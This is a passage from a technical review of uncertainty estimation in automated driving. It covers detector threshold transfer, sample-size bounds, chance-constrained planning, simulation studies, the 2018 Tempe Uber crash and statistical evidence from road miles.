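No threshold passed the selection at the 0.1% or 0.01% limit. The other three limits, combined with eight transfers, two scores and five random splits of the data, give 240 outcomes. With each frame counted as an independent observation, 168 of these outcomes were either applicable or not applicable.

At the 1% limit, the target was not applicable in all five divisions for only one transfer, the spatial score from nuScenes to KITTI. It was also not applicable in some divisions for two changes of distance, but this never happened for a change of weather. At the 10% limit, when a threshold was moved to far objects or into rain, the target was not applicable in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two scores. When a threshold was moved the other way, to near objects or clear weather, the target was always applicable.

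This pattern would worry an engineer, since a team naturally starts with near objects in good weather. However, the five divisions reuse the same recordings, so their agreement shows only that the outcome does not depend on how the data were divided.

### Why AUROC did not show the problem

A team might hope to find such failures by watching AUROC, the usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong. Patel and Jung compared it before and after four of the transfers that failed:

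| Transfer and score | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far on KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far on nuScenes, spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain on nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC fell with distance. In rain it rose slightly, even though the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17% at the exploratory limit of 10%. The main reason for this increase is that a larger share of all detections was wrong in rain. Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of the correct detections and 20% of the wrong ones in any weather. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts 46.9 correct and 6.6 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 of 100 are wrong, that share rises to 17%. The 70% and 20% are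 invented, but Patel and Jung measured the same rise, from 12% to 17%, when they pooled all accepted detections.

The average over frames rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames. A frame with one wrong detection out of ten counts as 0.1 in that average, while a frame whose only detection is wrong counts as 1.

The scale of the score differed between the datasets. The median spatial score of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold from nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%, even though the score separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI. An engineer who retrains a detector and keeps the old threshold could have the same problem.

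### How many recordings a guarantee needs

The minimum amount of data follows from the best possible case, in which the test finds no errors at all. If a detector's true error rate is α, the probability that n independent units all turn out free of errors is (1 − α)^n. To rule out an error rate of α with an error probability of δ, this probability has to be at most δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

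Both logarithms are negative, which reverses the inequality. For a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, n is at least 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 units are needed. Testing the threshold after a transfer takes more units, because Patel and Jung allow an error probability of only 2.5% at each end of the confidence interval.

| Limit on wrong detections | Error-free units to select a threshold | Error-free units to test it |
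|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

Dividing the limit by ten multiplies the required data by about ten. Halving the error probability adds only about 70 units at the 1% limit. With an exact binomial test, selecting a threshold at 1% takes 299 units if none are wrong and 473 if one is.

KITTI and nuScenes have thousands of validation frames, enough for the 1% limit if each frame counts as an independent sample. But the nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Selection alone requires twice that many scenes, and the test requires another 368.

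### Why a frame is not an independent unit

Annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so a 20-second scene yields about 40 of them. If the lidar detector mistakes a wet roadside hedge for a car in one frame, it may repeat the error in the next ten. Counting these repeats as ten independent errors, or ten consecutive correct frames as ten independent successes, overstates the amount of evidence in the recording.

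In a standard approximation from survey statistics, n frames are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames, where m is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same scene. With 40 frames per scene, 6,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,220 independent frames if the correlation is 0.1 and about 290 if it is 0.5. Patel and Jung have not yet measured the correlation, and they treat the whole scene as the unit unless someone shows that its frames are independent.

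Counting sequences changes the outcome completely. Only 5 of the 240 transfers were then decided. All 5 were applicable, and all were on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%. The nuScenes data had 68 scenes for selection and 67 for testing, which is enough for a limit of 10% but not 5%. The 9 to 12 rain scenes in each part were too few for any limit, as were the 20 or so KITTI drives. There is therefore good reason to suspect failures in rain and at long range, but no statistical proof of them.

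Counting scenes may be too strict, because it discards the variation within each scene. It may also be too lenient, because several nuScenes scenes come from the same drive and share a vehicle, a day and the weather. The 667 scenes needed to select and test a threshold at 1% would amount to less than four hours of recording, but a team would have to collect them from many different rainy drives.

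Dividing the data at random causes another problem, because one frame may be used to select the threshold and its near-copy from half a second later to test it. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with each whole sequence assigned to either selection or testing, while still counting individual frames. Every transfer that had failed in at least four of five divisions failed again in at least four. The direction of the results is therefore not an artefact of near-copies, but the stated error probability remains unreliable.

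### What rejection costs

A detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by accepting almost no detections. Patel and Jung count a frame without accepted detections as a frame without errors. If fewer than 1% of frames contain an accepted detection, the detector meets a 1% limit even if every accepted detection is wrong. One threshold came close to this when it was moved from KITTI to nuScenes, where it left almost no detections.

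They therefore report retention, the share of correct detections that survive the rejection. The thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the new condition itself kept only slightly more, with a median of at most 33%. Recalibrating for the new condition would therefore recover little of the loss, most of which comes from imposing a strict limit on a mediocre detector.

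Retention also doesn't count cars that the ensemble never detected. On nuScenes, the detections matched only 39.8% of all annotated cars before any rejection, although the annotations include very distant and barely visible cars. A threshold that kept 29% of the matched cars would pass about 12% of the annotated cars to the planner. The vehicle would rarely brake for a false detection, but it would be unsafe because it would miss most of the cars around it.

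Whether it is reasonable to reject an uncertain value depends on what can replace it. Groß and colleagues study a car that follows another and estimates how well the leading car's tyres grip the road. If the estimate is too uncertain, the software replaces it with the highest possible grip, which assumes that the leading car could brake very hard. The following car then keeps a larger distance, which takes up more road space but does not reduce safety. A rejected car detection has no such default, because the software must either ignore it and assume the road is free, or brake for it and bring back the false alarm that the threshold was meant to remove.

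Patel and Jung call for a second performance target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner. Engineers would test this target in the same conditions, and the test needs its own set of independent recordings. There may well be no threshold that meets both targets, as the night thresholds of Taylor and colleagues suggest. In that case, the remaining options are a better detector, another sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

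### How far the transfer results reach

The study covers one detector architecture, one kind of uncertainty estimate and one object class, cars. Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for about half the usual number of passes through the data, which may partly explain the low detection rate. A fully trained modern detector would probably have fewer wrong detections and a higher retention, but its thresholds might transfer better or worse. The study did not test pedestrians, who return far fewer lidar points than cars.

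Patel and Jung identified rainy scenes by the word "rain" in their descriptions, which does not distinguish a downpour from a wet road. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the rain may not have caused the higher rate of wrong detections in them.

Some of the detections counted as wrong may be real cars that the annotators left out. In one KITTI example, a threshold accepted 1,536 such detections inside the camera image that hardly overlapped any labelled car and overlapped no other labelled object. Nobody has checked how many of them are real cars.

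## Simulation studies of uncertainty in prediction and planning

A car can drive badly even if its detector meets a limit on incorrect bounding boxes, because the harm depends on what the tracker, predictor and planner do with each box. Engineers study these components together mostly in simulation, where they can repeat the same near miss many times and know exactly where every pedestrian is.

### From a box to a forecast

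Suppose the detector locates the woman at the kerb with a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each frame, and a tracker averages nine frames. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1 m. But if a water drop on the lens shifts all nine boxes the same way, averaging does not reduce this error, and a tracker that assumes independence still reports a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Groß and colleagues list such dependence between time steps as an open issue for their own methods.

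The tracker also estimates her speed. If she keeps walking at that speed, and the errors in position and speed are unrelated, the variance of her predicted position after t seconds is

σ(t)² = σ_p² + σ_v² t²

With σ_p = 0.3 m and σ_v = 0.2 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.5 m after two seconds and 0.85 m after four.

She may also change her mind, so many predictors output several trajectories, each with its own spread and a weight π_i. The collision probability of a plan is then

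P(collision) = Σ_i π_i P(collision | trajectory i)

Suppose the predictor gives a weight of 0.98 to the pedestrian waiting and 0.02 to her stepping out. At 50 km/h the car would hit her in 30% of the cases where she steps out, so the plan has a collision probability of 0.6%. If the limit is 0.1%, the planner has to slow the car until it would hit her in fewer than 5% of those cases. If the weight for stepping out were 0.002 instead, the collision probability at 50 km/h would be 0.06%, which is within the limit. The car's speed therefore depends on whether a very small weight is right. A predictor like AutoBot, which gave each of its six paths a weight of about one sixth in the tests by Navarro and colleagues, would not help here.

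Some planners avoid the weights by keeping the vehicle clear of every position the other road user could reach. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) points out that this merges all manoeuvres into one region regardless of their likelihood, which may cause the vehicle to freeze.

### A limit on collision probability

A planner with a chance constraint accepts a plan only if its collision probability is at most δ. In the simplest case the car passes a pedestrian whose sideways position error is Gaussian, and only an error towards the car matters. The margin between the car's side and her estimated position is then

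m = z · σ

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1 in 1,000, z is 3.09, so a standard deviation of 0.5 m requires a margin of about 1.55 m. (The limit is for illustration. A car that passed 50 pedestrians a day would use it up in 20 days.)

The same margin fails 5 times in 1,000 if the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, and 61 times in 1,000 if it is 1 m. Underestimating the standard deviation by a sixth therefore multiplies the risk of failure by five, and underestimating it by half multiplies the risk by about 60.

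Overestimating uncertainty makes the car leave more room than it needs. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, and a pedestrian is standing half a metre outside the lane. The gap is 1.3 m, so the car can leave a margin of 1.55 m by moving over 25 cm, which keeps it within the lane. If the detector reports an uncertainty of 1 m instead of 0.5 m, the margin grows to 3.09 m and the car has to cross the centre line by a metre. If there is oncoming traffic, it has to stop or crawl behind the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian is standing still.

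If box errors are normally distributed, a stricter limit on the failure rate requires little extra margin. A limit of one in a billion needs six standard deviations, or 3 m. But if one box in a hundred is a gross error with a standard deviation of 2 m, the 3 m margin fails about 7 times in 10,000, and nearly all the failures come from those boxes. An engineer learns very little about these rare errors by checking the calibration of 90% intervals.

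The margin also grows along the planned path. With the tracker's figures above, it is 1.55 m at two seconds and 2.64 m at four. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance* notes that in a narrow corridor the required clearance can exceed the width of the road, leaving the planner with no solution. The margin must be larger still if the limit applies to the whole path. If a plan has 20 time steps and each may fail once in 1,000, the path could fail up to 2% of the time. Dividing the limit for each step by 20 keeps the whole path within the original limit, but raises the margin at two seconds from 1.55 to 1.95 m. This is usually too cautious because the failures mostly overlap, since a pedestrian who is closer than estimated at one step probably still is at the next.

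Too much uncertainty in a prediction can also lead a planner to choose a riskier plan. Suppose an automated vehicle plans to cross the path of another car, and the two collide if that car is within 3 m of the crossing point when the vehicle reaches it. If the car's predicted position at that moment is centred on the crossing point with a standard deviation of 1 m, the collision probability is 99.7%. With a standard deviation of 10 m it is 24%, because most of the probability now lies outside the 3 m range. A planner that weighs collision probability against lost time would then rate the crossing as about a quarter as risky, only because the prediction is less certain. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) calls this effect probability dilution. A strict limit on collision probability would still rule out the crossing in this example, and a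 planner that instead widens a margin around each obstacle as uncertainty grows does not have the problem.

### Planners in closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what it encounters next. *Chance-Constrained MPPI* cites several studies in which vehicles drove needlessly slowly and collided much less often than the planner's limit allowed. It also finds no systematic comparison of planners' collision probabilities with collision rates in closed-loop runs. Such comparisons of confidence with outcome are routine for detectors.

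*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) connected several pedestrian predictors to the same planner and ran them on a fixed set of recorded scenes. With predictors whose spreads were better calibrated, the planner reached the goal more often and intruded less on the pedestrians' space, but it took somewhat longer and followed somewhat longer paths. A lower average position error did not by itself lead to better plans.

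How the planner uses the uncertainty estimate also matters. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) used an ensemble to predict the movement of recorded pedestrians as a robot travelled among them through a narrow corridor. It compared a fixed no-go zone, a barrier function (which limits how quickly the robot may approach the zone) and a chance constraint.

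| Pedestrians | Rule | Path (m) | Time (s) | Closest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No-go zone | 7.31 | 16.8 | 0.73 |
| One | Barrier function | 7.73 | 6.8 | 0.89 |
| One | Chance constraint | 7.66 | 7.2 | 0.42 |
| Several | No-go zone | 14.52 | 17.2 | 0.42 |
| Several | Barrier function | 7.50 | 6.0 | 0.28 |
| Several | Chance constraint | 9.31 | 16.4 | 0.18 |

The paper concludes that both alternatives beat the no-go zone on time, path length and minimum distance. Its figures support this for time, but the chance constraint brought the robot closer to people in both settings, and a gap of 18 cm would startle most pedestrians. The robot was slow, so the results are at best weak evidence about cars.

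### Four patterns for a distance controller

Groß and colleagues asked how much a vehicle gains from a run-time estimate compared with always assuming the worst. In their simulation, two vehicles drive in a platoon at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. The follower must keep the distance

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_F) − v²/(2b_L)

where v is the speed, ρ the reaction time, a the follower's acceleration before it reacts, and b_F and b_L the braking decelerations of follower and leader. The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance and the last is the leader's. The leader's deceleration depends on the friction coefficient μ of its tyres, which a learned model estimates. On a road with μ = 0.8, a leader at 70 km/h needs 24.1 m to stop. At the highest friction they considered possible, 1.1, it needs only 17.5 m. A follower that knows the road has a friction of 0.8 can therefore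 drive 6.6 m closer than one that has to assume 1.1.

Underestimating friction is the dangerous error. The four patterns differ in whether the model passes on a single friction value with its uncertainty or a whole distribution, and in whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation. With a single value, a supervisor accepts the value or replaces it with 1.1. With a distribution, a margin selector picks the lowest friction value that is safe enough. For a distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the selector uses about 0.885 at an allowed error of 1 in 100,000 and 0.895 at 1 in a million. Groß and colleagues applied the looser limit when a human supervised the controller, which was half the time, and the stricter limit otherwise.

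With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the worst-case assumption required an average distance of 14.67 m, and a single uncertainty figure fixed before release lowered it to 13.73 m. The patterns did better:

| The model passes on | Fixed limit | Limit depends on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| One value and its uncertainty | 12.65 m | 12.31 m |
| A distribution | 10.64 m | 10.36 m |

Passing on the distribution shortened the distance by about 2 m, while adapting the limit shortened it by about 0.3 m. The best pattern shortened it by 4.3 m, or 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the reduction was also 4.3 m, but this was 13% of a total of 33.35 m. The gain disappeared when the estimates were poor. At a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, no pattern improved on the worst case.

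Giving each uncertain input its own margin takes up more space than necessary. Two independent position errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, would each get a margin of 1.55 m, for a total of 3.09 m. Their combined standard deviation is 0.71 m, which requires a margin of only 2.19 m. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying one margin to the final distance.

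All these figures assume that the uncertainty estimate is right. The simulation draws the friction from a truncated Gaussian and calculates the margin from the same Gaussian, so the study measures the benefit of a perfect estimate without testing how much harm a bad one would do. To confirm a limit of 1 in a million on real roads, a team would need about three million independent error-free measurements. The averages also depend on how often each of the four weather conditions is assumed to occur. The assumed frequencies are 300, 100, 60 and 5 days a year, which add up to 465 days, so they can only be rough weights.

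### PURSS

The distance formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that prevents collisions if everyone follows them. The rules assume perfect perception. *PURSS*, a 2020 proposal by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, replaces each perceived value with a range that contains the true value at a chosen confidence level. The car may take an action only if the rules allow it for every state of the world within these ranges.

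In their example, the car in front has an estimated speed of 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. At 95% confidence the range is 28 to 32 m/s, and the follower has to assume 28 m/s because a slower car stops in a shorter distance. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², this adds 7.25 m to the following distance. To reduce the chance of error to one in a billion, the follower would have to assume 24 m/s and add about 20 m.

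PURSS treats object classes in the same way. If the software can't tell whether an object ahead is a vehicle or a fixed obstacle, it reports "obstruction", and the car chooses an action that is safe for both, such as stopping. Czarnecki's 2019 talk *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* derives requirements from this. The software must detect whether anything obstructs the lane, and give its distance to within 5 cm, in all but one in a billion cases. It may fail to tell a vehicle from a fixed obstacle once in 10,000 cases, with a tolerance of 25 cm. The graded requirements make sense, because confusing a van with a wall matters less than overlooking either. But exceeding 5 cm only once in a billion cases implies a standard deviation of 8 mm if the errors are Gaussian. Czarnecki concluded that machine learning could not be assured to the level that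 collision avoidance requires, and saw a role for it in anticipating risks further ahead.

The PURSS proposal includes no experiment comparable to the platoon study. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that caution may slow the car, but they leave this trade-off to future work. Groß and colleagues note that the proposal does not examine whether its assumptions are feasible or how it affects performance.

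### Uncertainty that changes the plan

PURSS also separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. Mistaking a pedestrian who walks at 0.1 m/s for one who stands still is harmless if the same actions are safe in both cases. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* uses this idea to decide when to use more computation. Its system, SIGMA, drives with a small on-board detector and queries a large vision-language model in the cloud only if resolving the uncertainty would probably improve the plan.

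SIGMA first enlarges each obstacle according to the detector's variances. The enlargement covers the larger of the two horizontal errors with a chosen probability. For standard deviations of 0.5 m and 99.9%, this comes to 1.74 m, a little more than the one-sided 1.55 m. The planner calculates the cost J of its best path around the enlarged obstacles. It then draws possible true positions for the obstacles, plans again for each, and averages the relative saving:

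gain = E[(J_cautious − J_resolved) / J_cautious]

If the cautious path has a penalty of 100, and the paths for three equally likely scenes have penalties of 100, 100 and 70, the expected gain is 10%. SIGMA sends the query if the gain outweighs the query's cost and delay and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

The tests ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On a 110 m route with seven vehicles and four objects unknown to the detector, the car averaged 25.9 seconds over ten runs without cloud help, 24.1 seconds when it queried the cloud every five seconds, and 22.4 seconds with SIGMA, which used two queries instead of four. At a junction with an unfamiliar truck and a doghouse, the car without help always failed because it was so cautious that the planner found no usable path. It got through in 23.4 seconds with regular queries and in 17.3 seconds,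 or 26% less, with SIGMA. The car was faster with SIGMA because it queried again behind the truck and then overtook it.

These results support the idea that asking at the right time helps, but they don't test the claim in the title. None of the methods compared with SIGMA sent a query whenever the detector was uncertain, so the results don't show how much the planning step improves on a simple uncertainty threshold. Timing alone also had an effect, since changing the fixed interval from 5 to 5.5 seconds reduced the time by 0.6 seconds, a third of SIGMA's lead. In another series with 30 runs per setting, SIGMA's success rate was over 6% higher than the next best method's, a difference of two runs.

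A more serious weakness is that the formula counts how much the plan improves if caution turns out to be unnecessary. If a sampled obstacle lies outside its enlarged region, the resolved plan is worse and the gain falls, so the possibility of unseen danger makes a query less likely. The sampling also moves only obstacles that the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian produces no alternative scenes and no gain. The earlier screening stage can also miss unfamiliar objects, as it flagged only 61% of the unknown objects in the test images as uncertain.

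### Models without a perception output

All these methods need an object with a position and a variance. End-to-end models use one network to go from camera images to a driving path, and *Interpretable Collision Avoidance* notes that joint training absorbs the uncertainty into shared parameters. The planner then has no bounding box to put a margin around. The planner that Dimlioglu and colleagues trained assigns probabilities to 16,384 candidate paths, but these measure uncertainty about where the car should go, which may be low even if the network has missed someone.

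Vision-language-action models are end-to-end models that also generate text explanations of their decisions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, note that such models, as delivered, don't output calibrated uncertainty estimates, and that a car maker who buys one usually can't retrain it or access its weights. They therefore tested Alpamayo R1, a model with ten billion parameters, as a black box. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, once with clean images and eight times with disturbed ones: four levels of pixel noise, two levels of fog, one darker version and one brighter version. For each type of scenario, they looked for the highest noise level at which the average distance from the recorded path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images.

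They also compared the model's paths with and without the disturbance. When the written explanation stayed the same, the paths differed by an average of 4.1 m, aggregated over 64 points. When it changed, they differed by 21.8 m. The changed cases were sorted by size into six bands, and the top two are classed as severe in the table. The last column gives the share of changed cases that were severe, multiplied by how often the explanation changed.

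| Scenario (clips) | Highest noise level within budget (95% interval) | Severe, if explanation changed | Severe, of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping (213) | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle (475) | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing (177) | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Right turn (40) | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal (302) | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% | 2.9% |
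| Intersection (344) | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that one noise limit for the whole operational design domain is too coarse, because the scenarios that tolerate the most noise also have the worst failures. Their claim about the severity of failures is well supported. A model that misses a stop signal drives on, while one that misjudges a lane edge drifts a little. The evidence from the noise limits is much weaker. Every interval reaches 70, the highest level tested, and across all classified clips the average error at that level exceeded the error budget by 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m). Because the budget is a percentage, it also allows more additional error in scenarios that were inaccurate to begin with (37 cm at stop signals, against 20 cm in lane keeping).

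A change in the explanation can't serve directly as a warning on the road, because detecting it requires the undisturbed image. A car could deliberately add noise to its own images and check whether the explanation changes, much as dropout disturbs a network, but this requires running a very large model several times. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the model's steering did not affect its later inputs, so the results do not show whether it would have recovered from a bad path a moment later or made it worse.

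### How certain is a simulated crash rate?

To estimate a crash probability in simulation, engineers fit a model of traffic behavior, such as how closely other cars cut in, to recorded data, then draw scenarios from the model and count crashes. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) separates two sources of error in this estimate. Simulation uncertainty comes from the limited number of simulated scenarios, and running more of them reduces it. Input uncertainty comes from the limited number of recordings used to fit the model, so it remains however many scenarios are run.

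Small errors in a simulation's inputs can cause large errors in the computed probability of a rare event. Suppose a crash occurs when an exponentially distributed quantity exceeds ten times its mean. The probability of a crash is then e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 in 100,000. A mean estimated from 100 recordings is typically off by 10%. If the estimate is 10% too high, the computed probability is 11.3 in 100,000, two and a half times the true value.

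Huang and colleagues measure this effect with the bootstrap, a method that imitates the collection of new data:

1. Draw a new set of recordings at random from the old one, with repetition, or from the fitted model.
2. Fit the traffic model again, which gives slightly different parameters θ_i.
3. Calculate the crash probability under θ_i.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

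Done directly, with 100,000 simulations for each set of parameters, this would take 100 million simulations. Huang and colleagues run only the first 100,000 and reweight them. If a scenario ξ_j is twice as probable under θ_i as under the original parameters θ, it counts double:

P_i = (1/n) Σ_j [p(ξ_j | θ_i) / p(ξ_j | θ)] · g(ξ_j)

Here g(ξ_j) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with a correction if the engineers deliberately sampled dangerous scenarios more often. Active testing uses the same principle for labels.

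One study tested its method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a Gaussian value lies more than five standard deviations above its mean. A nominal 95% interval that covered only simulation uncertainty contained the answer 1.8% of the time with 100 data points and 19% of the time with 10,000. The bootstrap interval contained it 94.3% and 94.9% of the time, respectively. In a driving example with 12,304 recorded lane changes in front of a car on a motorway, including input uncertainty made the upper bound on the crash probability about 1.5 times as high.

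The bootstrap assumes that the traffic model has the right form. If close cut-ins are more common than an exponential curve allows, all 1,000 refitted curves share the same error, and the interval can be narrow and wrong. The bootstrap also assumes that the simulator correctly predicts which scenarios end in a crash.

### What a simulator leaves out

The results of simulation studies depend on how the simulated sensors behave, and many studies simplify the sensors or leave them out. The platoon study draws friction values from a formula. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* trained and tested its detector for unknown objects on CARLA images, after removing partly hidden objects. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used real recordings but disturbed all cameras at once and in the same way, whereas real rain may leave a drop on one lens and slow the traffic. Such simplifications especially affect uncertainty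 estimates, which respond to small differences between images. A detector may be uncertain in simulated rain because the rain looks artificial, and confident in real rain that hides a pedestrian. Engineers can check for this by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing the detector's errors and uncertainty in the two versions, but only for conditions that somebody has recorded.

A simulator also can't supply the frequency of the scenarios. The crash rate per kilometre is

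rate = Σ_s (encounters with scenario s per km) · P(crash | s)

If one cut-in in a million ends in a crash in simulation, a car that meets a cut-in every 10 km would crash once in 10 million km, and a car that meets one every 2 km would crash once in 2 million km. The encounter rate has to be measured in real traffic. The estimated crash rate also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to simulate, however often it occurs.

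## Evidence from vehicles in operation

Data from vehicles on public roads show how often each scenario occurs and how the whole system handles it. The best-documented failure is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

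### The Tempe crash

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. It was night, the road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
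| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and left lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

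The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified a woman crossing the road, it lost the record of her movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, only harder braking than the software allowed could have prevented the collision. The design then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. After that second, full braking could no longer avoid the crash, so the design called only for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 63 km/h just before it hit her. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so under ISO 21448 this was an insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

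### What an uncertainty signal could have changed

The car could have used the changes of class as a sign of uncertainty, without any extra network. At 2.6 seconds before impact, after several changes, it was still nearly 50 m from the point of impact. It needed about 42 m to stop within the software's limits on braking force and how quickly that force could build up. A rule that started braking after repeated changes of class could therefore have prevented the crash, though only narrowly if braking had started that late.

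But the planner would have had to slow down for an object of uncertain class even though no predicted path crossed the car's own. PURSS proposes this kind of caution. A planner that weighs each predicted path by its probability would have calculated almost no risk, because the woman was predicted either to stand still or to follow the left lane, and both paths kept her out of the car's way. The system was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The predictors in an ensemble could all have predicted the same wrong paths if they shared this omission.

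A reliable estimate might also have made the one-second delay unnecessary by separating real emergencies from false alarms, but at that point braking could only have reduced the impact speed.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the technical changes Uber made after the crash, and an uncertainty estimate is not among them. The later software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it no longer suppresses emergency braking. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018 and reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

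Many of the NTSB's findings concern problems that no uncertainty estimate would have changed. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the company rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated the collision with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

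### Why road miles alone are weak evidence

At the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. From September 2016 until the crash, its vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. They were the striking vehicle in only two, neither of which involved a pedestrian. This record did not reveal the gap in the design, although operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between intersections.

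Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles would be enough. The basic calculation uses the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of test frames. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than λ per mile, a fleet needs

m ≥ 2.996 / λ

miles without a death. For one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate on American roads, this is 300 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need almost 14 years, and Uber's runs on the Tempe route covered about a five-hundredth of the distance.

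Proving an improvement over human drivers takes much longer. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would typically have to drive about 7 billion miles, with about 56 deaths, to demonstrate at 95% confidence that it was safer.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. A software update can change it, and miles driven on an empty motorway provide little evidence about safety on a city street at night. Engineers can instead count near misses or detection errors, which are far more common than deaths, but then they have to show how such events relate to crashes.

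### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about a system before it goes into operation, from tests, the development process or similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the system's record on the road, but it normally requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 decisions". It then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the safety claim among all those consistent with the statements.

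For n decisions without a failure, the lowest confidence that the failure probability is at most b is

a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where a is the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, a stricter target than b. In the worst case, good software fails with probability ε and bad software with a probability just above b, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as the assessor's statements allow.

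Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before seeing any road data, that the system's probability of failure per decision is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000. This takes about 8,300 failure-free decisions, compared with about 30,000 under the zero-failure bound, which uses no prior. With a prior confidence of 50%, the assessor needs about 32,700 decisions, so the prior doesn't reduce the driving required. With a prior confidence of 95%, the assessor needs no driving. The evidence for the prior therefore needs as much scrutiny as the road data.

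### What a coarse log permits an assessor to claim

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a log that records when a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Their example is a monitor that checks the planner's proposals and allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by not intervening when it should (a false negative).

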